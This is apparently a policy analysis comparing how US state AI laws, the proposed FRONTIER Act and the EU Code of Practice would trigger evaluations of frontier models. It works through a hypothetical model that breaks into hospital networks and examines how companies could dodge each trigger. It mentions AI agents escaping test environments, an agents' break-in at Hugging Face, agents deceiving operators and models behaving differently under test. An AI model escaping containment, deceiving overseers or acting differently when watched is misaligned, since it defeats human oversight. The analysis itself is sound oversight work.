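The model could break into hospital networks from the start. The company missed this in its own tests because it gave the model too few tools. The table shows the number of days from first internal use to the first action under each trigger.

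| Trigger | First action | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, quarterly | The company sends the states an internal-use summary | 31 March 2027 | 44 |
| Release | The company publishes a transparency report | 1 May | 75 |
| Fixed date, half-yearly | An independent assessor reports | 1 July | 136 |
| Danger finding | The Commerce Secretary could restrict the model | 10 October | 237 |
| Incident | The company files a 72-hour report | 28 November | 286 |
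| Fixed date, yearly | The company hires a compliance auditor | 1 January 2028 | 320 |

The half-yearly assessment and the danger finding come from the FRONTIER Act, and the other dates come from the state laws. The example is set up as if the Act were already fully in force and the company were big enough to need an independent verification organization (IVO). If only California's 15-day limit applied, the incident report would be due on 10 December, day 298. 10 October is the first day the Secretary could act on the researcher's evidence, and 1 January is the first day the Illinois audit duty applies, so neither is a deadline.

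### What people would learn at each date

Officials would probably learn very little on 31 March. The summary might say that the company had assessed the risk from internal use and found it low. Without the test data, the state office could not tell that the hacking tests were too easy. The summary might not even mention the model. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that had not yet assessed the model would arguably have nothing to summarise.

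The public transparency report on 1 May would summarise the tests and their results, but it would not have to list the tools the model had. European officials would get more detail. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, requires the model report to explain how testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official who read a few of these samples could see that the model had been working without ordinary hacking tools. The report must also describe any use of the model in developing other models, so the AI Office would learn about the work done since February.

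Some of that detail could arrive after the launch. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report with its safety justification and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, or about 21 May in this case.

The IVO's report on 1 July has the best chance of exposing the weak tests. The IVO could read the full records, interview the testers and recommend harder tests. Under the bill in the U.S. Congress, the company would then have until 15 July to describe its response and until 31 July to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the company repeated the hacking tests in August with better tools, it could find the problem almost three months before the hospital incident. This depends on the IVO noticing that the tests were weak, because the bill leaves the choice of methods to the IVO's licensed plan and to future regulations.

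The researcher has found the capability by 10 October, which leaves 41 days to act before the incident. If the IVO decided on 10 October that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary by 13 October. If it also withdrew its earlier finding that the risk was acceptable, it would have to send a supplemental report by 17 October, and the company's response would be due at the Commerce Department by 7 November. All of these deadlines fall before the incident, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide whether to issue an order.

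Officials would learn from the incident report on 28 November what happened at one hospital, but not how many other networks the model could break into. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary for AI Security order an extra assessment to find out, again without a deadline.

The auditor would not start work until 1 January 2028. If the audit took 90 days and the company used its full 30 days before publishing, the public could read the result on 30 April, day 440. The auditor could check whether the company's May 2027 description of its tests was honest, but would not have to say that the tests were too easy.

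### How much depends on the calendar

The internal-use summary comes before the release only because a quarter happened to end while the model was still internal. If a company is equally likely to start using a model internally on any day, and releases it L days later, the chance that a date recurring every T days falls in between is L/T, or 100% if L is at least T. With the example's 75 days of internal use, the chance is 82% for a quarterly date, 41% for a half-yearly one and 21% for an annual one. With 30 days, the quarterly chance would be 33%.

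The timing in the example is also somewhat unfavorable to the annual audit. The incident happens on day 278, and an annual date would fall before then 76% of the time (278/365). The chance that the audit would be finished by then is 43%, because the work and publication take 120 days and the auditor would have to start within the first 158.

### What changes if the facts change

**The company never releases the model.** No release duty applies, and the researcher never gets access, so the demonstration on 10 October doesn't happen. An agent could still escape while doing the company's own work. Under the state laws alone, officials would have received only three confidential summaries before the incident. The IVO's July report would be the only outside review, and a danger finding would depend on the IVO, an employee or the company raising the alarm.

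**The capability comes from the September modification.** The March summary, the May report and the July assessment could all be excellent and still find nothing, because the model was not yet dangerous. Counting from 1 September instead, the order changes:

- A new transparency report is due the same day.
- The next internal-use summary is due after 29 days.
- A danger finding is possible after 39 days.
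- The incident report is due after 88 days.
- The IVO's next regular report and the start of the audit both come after 122 days.

The EU Code handles this case best. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety justification, the company must finish a full reassessment before it puts the changed model on the market. The six-monthly schedule would be much slower, because an updated report in September would restart the six months and the next scheduled update would not be due until 1 March 2028.

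**The company never detects the incident.** It files no incident report, and the other dates stay the same. Signatories of the Code must also check sources outside their own logs, such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases. A news story about the hospital might lead the company to check what its model did that day. The American state laws do not require companies to search outside sources.

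**The company is too small.** Suppose it has revenue of $300 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. The states would not require internal-use summaries or an audit. The May report would still be due, but it would not have to mention risk tests. People outside the company might not learn of any danger until the researcher's demonstration on 10 October. The FRONTIER Act would count this company as large and require summaries and audits, but not an IVO.

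A company can also drop out of the states' heavier tier just as a new duty begins. If its revenue was $600 million in 2026 and $480 million in 2027, it would count as large throughout 2027 but not from 1 January 2028, when the Illinois audit duty takes effect.

**If the company publishes the weights on 1 September instead of modifying the model**, the trigger dates hardly change, but any trigger after 1 September comes too late to stop outsiders from getting the capability. The danger finding comes 39 days too late. The company may also never hear about incidents involving copies that other people run.

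It is unclear whether publishing the weights would require a new transparency report in California, because customers have been using the same weights since May. The FRONTIER Act would settle the question, because it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed and gives releasing weights as an example.

In the table below, "reached" means that the duty falls due, or the power becomes available, before the hospital incident (in the last row, before the company publishes the weights). "Late" means after that event, and "missed" means never. A model can be "reached" without anyone finding the problem.

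| Case | Internal-use summary | Release duty | Half-yearly assessment | Danger finding | Incident report | Annual audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached | Late | Late |
| Never released | Reached | Missed | Reached | Missed, unless the IVO or an insider raises the alarm | Late | Late |
| Capability comes from the modification | Reached | Reached, if the company accepts that the change is substantial | Late, unless the IVO reports early | Reached | Late | Late |
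| Incident never detected | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached | Missed | Late |
| Revenue of $300 million a year | Missed | Reached, but without risk results | Missed | Reached | Late | Missed |
| Weights published | Reached | Reached | Reached | Late | Late or missed | Late |

No single trigger reaches the model in time in all six cases. The internal-use summary and the release duty each miss only one, and they miss different ones, so a law with both would cover all six. But these are also the two duties under which the company itself chooses the tests and writes them up.

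### The cheapest way around each trigger

Weak tests undermine several triggers. The invented company's easy hacking test would produce a reassuring summary in March, a reassuring public report in May and no evidence for a danger finding. A company could also choose an easy test on purpose, which would save money. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for tests. Under the Code, evaluations should be at least "state-of-the-art" and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which could cover the quality of tests.

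The **internal-use summary** is easiest to delay in California, where a company can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies itself. If the invented company chose to report every six months, its first summary would be due on 30 June, day 135, two months after the public got the model. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow a different schedule only if an official agrees, which mostly prevents this delay.

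None of them clearly closes the other gap, which is that a company may have no assessment to summarise. A law could require each summary to list every frontier model in internal use and to include an assessment of any that staff had used for more than, say, 30 days. A duty based on use, one of the options that Kwon and Casper discuss, could apply even sooner. If it applied when the company first let the model work on its code, the assessment would be due on day 0 instead of day 44.

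To avoid a second **release duty** in September, the company could call the change minor. The FRONTIER Act would have officials write criteria for substantial modifications, but its definition covers changes in how a model is deployed, such as new features or fine-tuning options. Read literally, that definition might not cover retraining the model to be much better at hacking and selling it in the same way. The Code's wording is better on this point, since its examples of material changes include further training, access to more tools and more computing power for each answer. An American law could combine that list with the FRONTIER Act's explicit mention of weights.

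The Code lets a company skip the **six-monthly update** if it plans to launch a more capable model within a month. This exemption would be easy to abuse, because the company could skip the update and then postpone the launch. Requiring the update immediately if the launch is postponed would solve this.

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is harder to tighten without losing its benefits. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of the same model. If the company shows that the largest is safe and protects the others in a similar way, it has little extra work to do for the smaller two. However, an outside evaluator should probably confirm the comparison when the models differ in their training or tools.

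Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would decide how often to report, within the six-month limit, so a company could not postpone the assessment. The company could still be slow to hand over records. To address this, the bill would require the IVO to describe any material limits on its access and would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that fail to provide access.

A company could make a **danger finding** less likely by banning safety testing in its terms of service and closing the accounts of researchers who did it anyway. The American laws and bills don't directly address this. Under the Code, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

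However, a signatory can normally delay publication of the findings for up to 30 business days. If the researcher told the company on 10 October, that period would end around 19 November, the day before the hospital incident. The company could ask for longer if publication would increase the risk, a sensible exception for a hacking method. Legislators could keep the delay for publication but let researchers tell a regulator immediately.

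A company could most easily delay the **incident report** by investigating slowly. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, requires a report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A company could argue that this lets it choose the later deadline. If it had grounds for a reasonable belief on 25 November but made its determination on 15 December, it would report by 18 December (day 306) instead of 28 November (day 286). A court might well reject that reading, but adding "whichever is earlier" would remove the doubt. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

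A company can easily delay the **annual audit**, though it would struggle to avoid it altogether. If the company waited until 31 December 2028 to hire its first auditor, the audit would start on day 685 instead of day 320. The FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for hiring the first auditor but, like the Illinois law, sets none for finishing the audit. A deadline for the report would be more useful than one for hiring.

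Deliberately staying below the **revenue threshold** would usually be expensive, because a company would have to give up sales. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act also count affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting in two. The more serious gap is still the well-funded laboratory that has little to sell. The FRONTIER Act would cover such a laboratory if it applied to developers that met either its revenue test or its spending test, instead of both. This change would probably add few small firms, because the law would still apply only to companies that had started training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

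## How do current proposals combine the triggers, and who objects?

The FRONTIER Act uses all four triggers, and section 5 combines several of them in one duty. That section would require very large developers to have an independent verification organization (IVO), which would have to act on set dates and in response to incidents, changes to a model and its own discoveries. Other federal proposals from 2026 rely more on continuous testing or on evaluators who work inside the companies.

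### What an IVO would judge

An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its safety rules, but an IVO would also have to decide whether those rules are good enough.

Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, a company's precautions are acceptable if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass, though many people would refuse a 1% chance of harm on that scale. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits. Safety testers have no special skill at that, and would probably rely on the developer's own forecasts.

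The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check fixes, and its staff's qualifications. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

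The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO's methods become obsolete, or if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard. In the second case, an IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. An IVO would therefore have good reason to put its concerns in writing.

### One problem, with its deadlines

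Suppose a very large developer sells a chatbot with a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens. The IVO finds the filter adequate in March. In May the company gives the chatbot a memory of past conversations, and in June the IVO discovers that users can now get around the filter by spreading a dangerous question over several days.

| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the company. It finds the filter adequate and recommends covering more languages | At least every 6 months |
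| 15 March | The company tells the IVO what it will do | 14 days from the report |
| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | 7 days from the company's reply |
| 31 March | The company files its own report with the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's | 30 days from the report |
| 10 May | The company adds the memory feature and publishes a transparency report | By the day of release |
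| 8 June | The IVO determines that its March finding no longer holds | None |
| 11 June | The IVO refers the model to the Commerce Secretary, if it also determined on 8 June that the risk is catastrophic and imminent | 72 hours |
| 15 June | The IVO sends a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the company | 7 days |
| 22 June | The company replies to the IVO | 7 days from the supplemental report |
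| 29 June | The IVO gives an opinion on the reply | 7 days |
| 6 July | The company sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion | 21 days from the supplemental report |

The supplemental report is the most valuable part of this design. Without it, the Under Secretary might not hear about the problem until the next regular report on 1 September, 78 days later. But the seven-day period starts when the IVO makes its determination, and the bill does not limit how long the IVO may take to make one. An IVO that saw the first signs on 20 May could spend weeks confirming them.

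The Under Secretary could also have ordered an "ad hoc" assessment in May, if the memory feature counted as a substantial modification, or later in response to an incident. The same power covers repeating an IVO's work to check it. The order can go to "a licensed IVO", so the Under Secretary can apparently bring in a second one if the first seems too lenient. The Under Secretary doesn't have to order any of these assessments, so a busy office could let every modification pass without one.

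The company may keep selling the chatbot throughout these steps. Section 5 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for missing a deadline, denying access or misrepresenting something, but not for failing to fix the filter. Suppose the IVO concludes on 29 June that the company's fix is inadequate, but the danger is not imminent. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order. The Under Secretary could require another assessment, and might be able to require the fix itself, because the bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The force of an IVO's findings would depend heavily on those rules.

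### What the assessment cycle leaves out

Only the very large developers would need an IVO. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praises the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) for covering "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and sparing start-ups red tape. This narrow coverage is reasonable as long as the most dangerous models are those that take the most computing power to build, but much less so if a smaller company finds a way to reach the same abilities with less.

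The cycle could also start very late. A very large developer would have to hire its IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, but the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If Congress enacted the same text on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first suitable IVO then got its licence on 1 December 2027, developers could wait until 1 December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until 1 June 2029. At its recent pace of about one model every 72 days, OpenAI would have released about 11 models between enactment and that report.

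The Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill tells the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would normally be a reason to lower the computing threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2027 could be matched by one that took 7.5 × 10^25 in 2029. The later model would fall outside the Act, although it was just as dangerous.

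Finally, the bill does not require any model to pass an assessment before release. If the company in the example had launched an entirely new model on 2 March, the IVO's next regular report could have come six months later. The IVO's continuing access would let it examine the model before launch, but the bill does not require it to, and the company would not have to wait for the results.

### The other proposals

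Anthropic has put forward three versions of its ideas in six months. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would require developers to test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators and disclose risks and incidents. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists a risk report at least every six months, incident reports within 15 days and at least one independent evaluator for each developer. The framework called for a system to rate and assign evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

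The draft bill that leaked in October was weaker. Under it, evaluators would register themselves for periodic evaluations, and Hashim notes that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model.

Amodei set out a stricter outline in November with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI (including the 60-to-90-day wait), and slower AI development overall. The outline leaves open many of the details that cause problems in the FRONTIER Act, such as when a training run begins.

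Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and audits would check compliance. Systems with dangerous capabilities would face closer review, which is a form of capability trigger. Developers would also report incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

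A committee aide suggested dividing the tests by subject. Government specialists would examine whether a model can help design biological or nuclear weapons, and outside testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This makes sense because much of the knowledge needed for the weapons tests is secret. But "continuous" testing still needs a rule about which tests to repeat and how soon after a change, and the framework has no legislative text that sets one.

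A separate group of senators has been negotiating a bill with a "duty of care", a general obligation to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps. The trigger would then be an official's request, which could come at any time, but officials would have to know whom to ask and about what. A developer could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model.

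According to Stan, the negotiators are Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they disagree about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges".

| Proposal | What would set off an evaluation | Who would evaluate | Status, December 2026 |
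|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | A date, an IVO's own discovery, or an official's order, for example after an incident or modification | Federally licensed IVO | In House committees |
| Anthropic's October draft | A date | Evaluators who register themselves | Leaked draft; Anthropic has promised changes |
| Amodei's November plan | The start of training or internal use | The company, with outside checks and embedded evaluators | Outline only |
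| Cantwell's framework | Nothing in particular, because testing is continuous | Government and outside groups | Principles without bill text |
| Senate negotiators' draft | An official's request, if senators agree on it | Undecided | Talks stalled in September |

None of these is close to becoming law. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) called the Senate negotiators' bill the one most likely to lead to action in 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, by Everett and Gold (2026), reports that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait until the post-election session, which ends on 3 January. In the House, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging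 Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill is still in committee.

### Evaluators who are already inside

An evaluator with permanent access to a company does not need a trigger to begin work. Two developers are trying this voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, the evaluation nonprofit, had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

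OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

An embedded evaluator could catch problems sooner than any of the triggers would. If a company let a new model launch training runs, someone with employee-like access might know the next day, while a half-yearly report would come 91 days later on average. Staff might also mention worries in conversation that they would never put in a report. An evaluator who has watched a model develop for months can also more easily tell whether it behaves differently in tests.

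OpenAI's agreed scopes place an important limit on what evaluators can examine. An organisation that has agreed to study a model's internal workings may have no right to look at how the company protects its weights, and a serious problem could fall outside every evaluator's scope. The right to redact also matters, because much of an AI company's information can count as "confidential". Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could see an IVO's full report, and the Under Secretary could review a redaction that looked too broad. Under the voluntary arrangements, the company and its evaluators agree on who sees the full report and what is redacted.

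No federal or state law requires these companies to keep their evaluators. A company could end the arrangement after a damaging report or let it lapse when money is short, and the evaluators know this. A statute could fix that by requiring companies to give evaluators access and forbidding them to dismiss an evaluator without telling the government. Amodei wants embedded evaluators written into legislation, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supported similar steps across the industry.

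Being present is also not enough to get a problem fixed. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners knew about its weaknesses and had legal authority over it, while METR's staff have only the knowledge. It is probably sensible to combine permanent access with fixed reporting deadlines, so that an evaluator who finds something cannot be talked into waiting to tell officials. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this. It would give an IVO continuing access, so that it could notice problems, and require it to report them under seven-day and 72-hour limits.

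### Should a federal law override the states?

The fiercest dispute is about whether to override state laws. In June, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act itself, introduced in July, would override a narrower set of state laws, but with no end date. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and assessments, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as its targets.

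Supporters want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in each state. A company that had to report the same incident to three states in three formats would spend time on paperwork during an emergency. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". States would keep a role, because their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers for violations. States could also still enforce general laws, such as consumer protection laws, and laws that protect children from AI.

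The federal rules would be stricter than the state laws on some points, such as stolen weights and independent assessment. State protections for whistleblowers would probably remain in force, because section 9 concerns disclosures by developers, not their staff.

Opponents worry about what states could no longer do. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's override of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by those laws into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it did too little to justify the override. Their objection has some force against the July bill too, because section 9 overrides more state law than the bill's own duties replace.

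An established firm with high revenue but less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act. It would no longer need a published safety framework or a yearly audit, and no state could require them. States also couldn't impose these requirements on a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because section 9's limits on state law apply to AI models of any size. Officials could only raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover either case.

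The dates are a second problem. The override in Section 9 has no starting date, so it would presumably apply on enactment. The federal duties to have a framework and an audit would begin a year later, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. If the override reached existing laws at once, a developer could go months without having to report incidents to any agency, and up to a year without a binding framework. The sponsors' summary indicates that existing state laws would not stay in force, although a company could argue otherwise from the word "new". Congress could easily prevent these gaps by delaying each part of the override until the matching federal duty begins.

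States could also follow Illinois and accept compliance with an equally strict federal law. This would avoid most of the duplicate paperwork while still letting states require more. It would not satisfy companies that object to the stricter state rules themselves.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a similar imbalance in a proposal OpenAI published in June, which described the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess developers. The FRONTIER Act gives more detail on the assessors, but regulations would still have to set the minimum standards for their work.

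Anthropic's position on overriding state laws has changed. In June, according to The Decoder, it wanted Congress to override them only with a federal system at least as strict, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the override to be "surgical". The October draft would have overridden the three state laws. By November, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wanted any federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also argued that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and would accept an override on ordinary matters such as labelling AI content, but only a very narrow one on frontier safety.

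The FRONTIER Act does not itself block every kind of state rule for developers. A mandatory waiting period, such as the one in California's SB 27, would arguably survive because it is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement, though developers would no doubt challenge it.

### Capture, lenient evaluators and cost

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November plan had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation draws this accusation.

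The phrase covers two worries. One is that a leading company wants rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. The proposals mostly address this by covering only big developers, although a rule for everyone who trains a frontier model could still hurt a newcomer. The other worry is that a company will help write rules that are easy on itself. The October draft is better evidence of this, since critics attacked it as too weak. Either way, a company's motives are a poor guide to whether a particular clause would work, and legislators can check that directly.

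Charlie Bullock warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit. The FRONTIER Act's licensing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a developer would still choose and pay its IVO and could prefer the mildest of the licensed ones. The threat of losing a licence helps only if someone discovers that the IVO missed a problem, which might take a disaster. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed, unless a victim can show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A small nonprofit could hardly accept the risk of a billion-dollar claim without some protection, but under this rule a careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence. The assignment system in Anthropic's June framework is a better answer, because an evaluator has less reason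 to please a company that did not choose it.

Assigning evaluators only works if there are enough of them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. If only two organisations qualified, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke either licence, because doing so would leave several developers without an assessor.

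Cost is a weak objection to IVOs. A company just over the top tier's threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years would average about $1.7 billion a year, so an assessor that cost $5 million a year would take 0.3% of its revenue. The compliance audit could be a heavier burden for companies in the tier below. A start-up just over that tier's threshold of $50 million in revenue over three years would average about $17 million a year, and a $1 million audit would take 6% of that. But the start-up must also spend $333 million a year on AI to qualify, and the audit would equal only 0.3% of that spending.

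### Are any of these rules fast enough?

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days. An IVO that recognised an imminent catastrophe on the first day would have until the fourth to refer it. The main protection against such an incident has to be in place beforehand, through secure test environments and monitoring that can stop an agent immediately. This is the argument for the containment language that Subramanyam wanted.

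Rules can also become outdated between one Congress and the next. Hashim's strongest criticism of the October draft is that it would override state laws while leaving the Commerce Department unable to set standards later. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, says a law that overrides the states should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". The FRONTIER Act does better, because the Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for company frameworks every year and would have to withdraw the licence of an IVO with obsolete methods. But new rules would normally need a public comment period, and a developer might release two or three models before they took effect.

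Subramanyam called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" and "only the first step", and wanted a bill that could pass in this Congress. That is a fair reason to accept gaps that a later law can close, but a weaker reason to override state laws with no end date, because states could not cover those gaps while Congress decided whether to pass another law.
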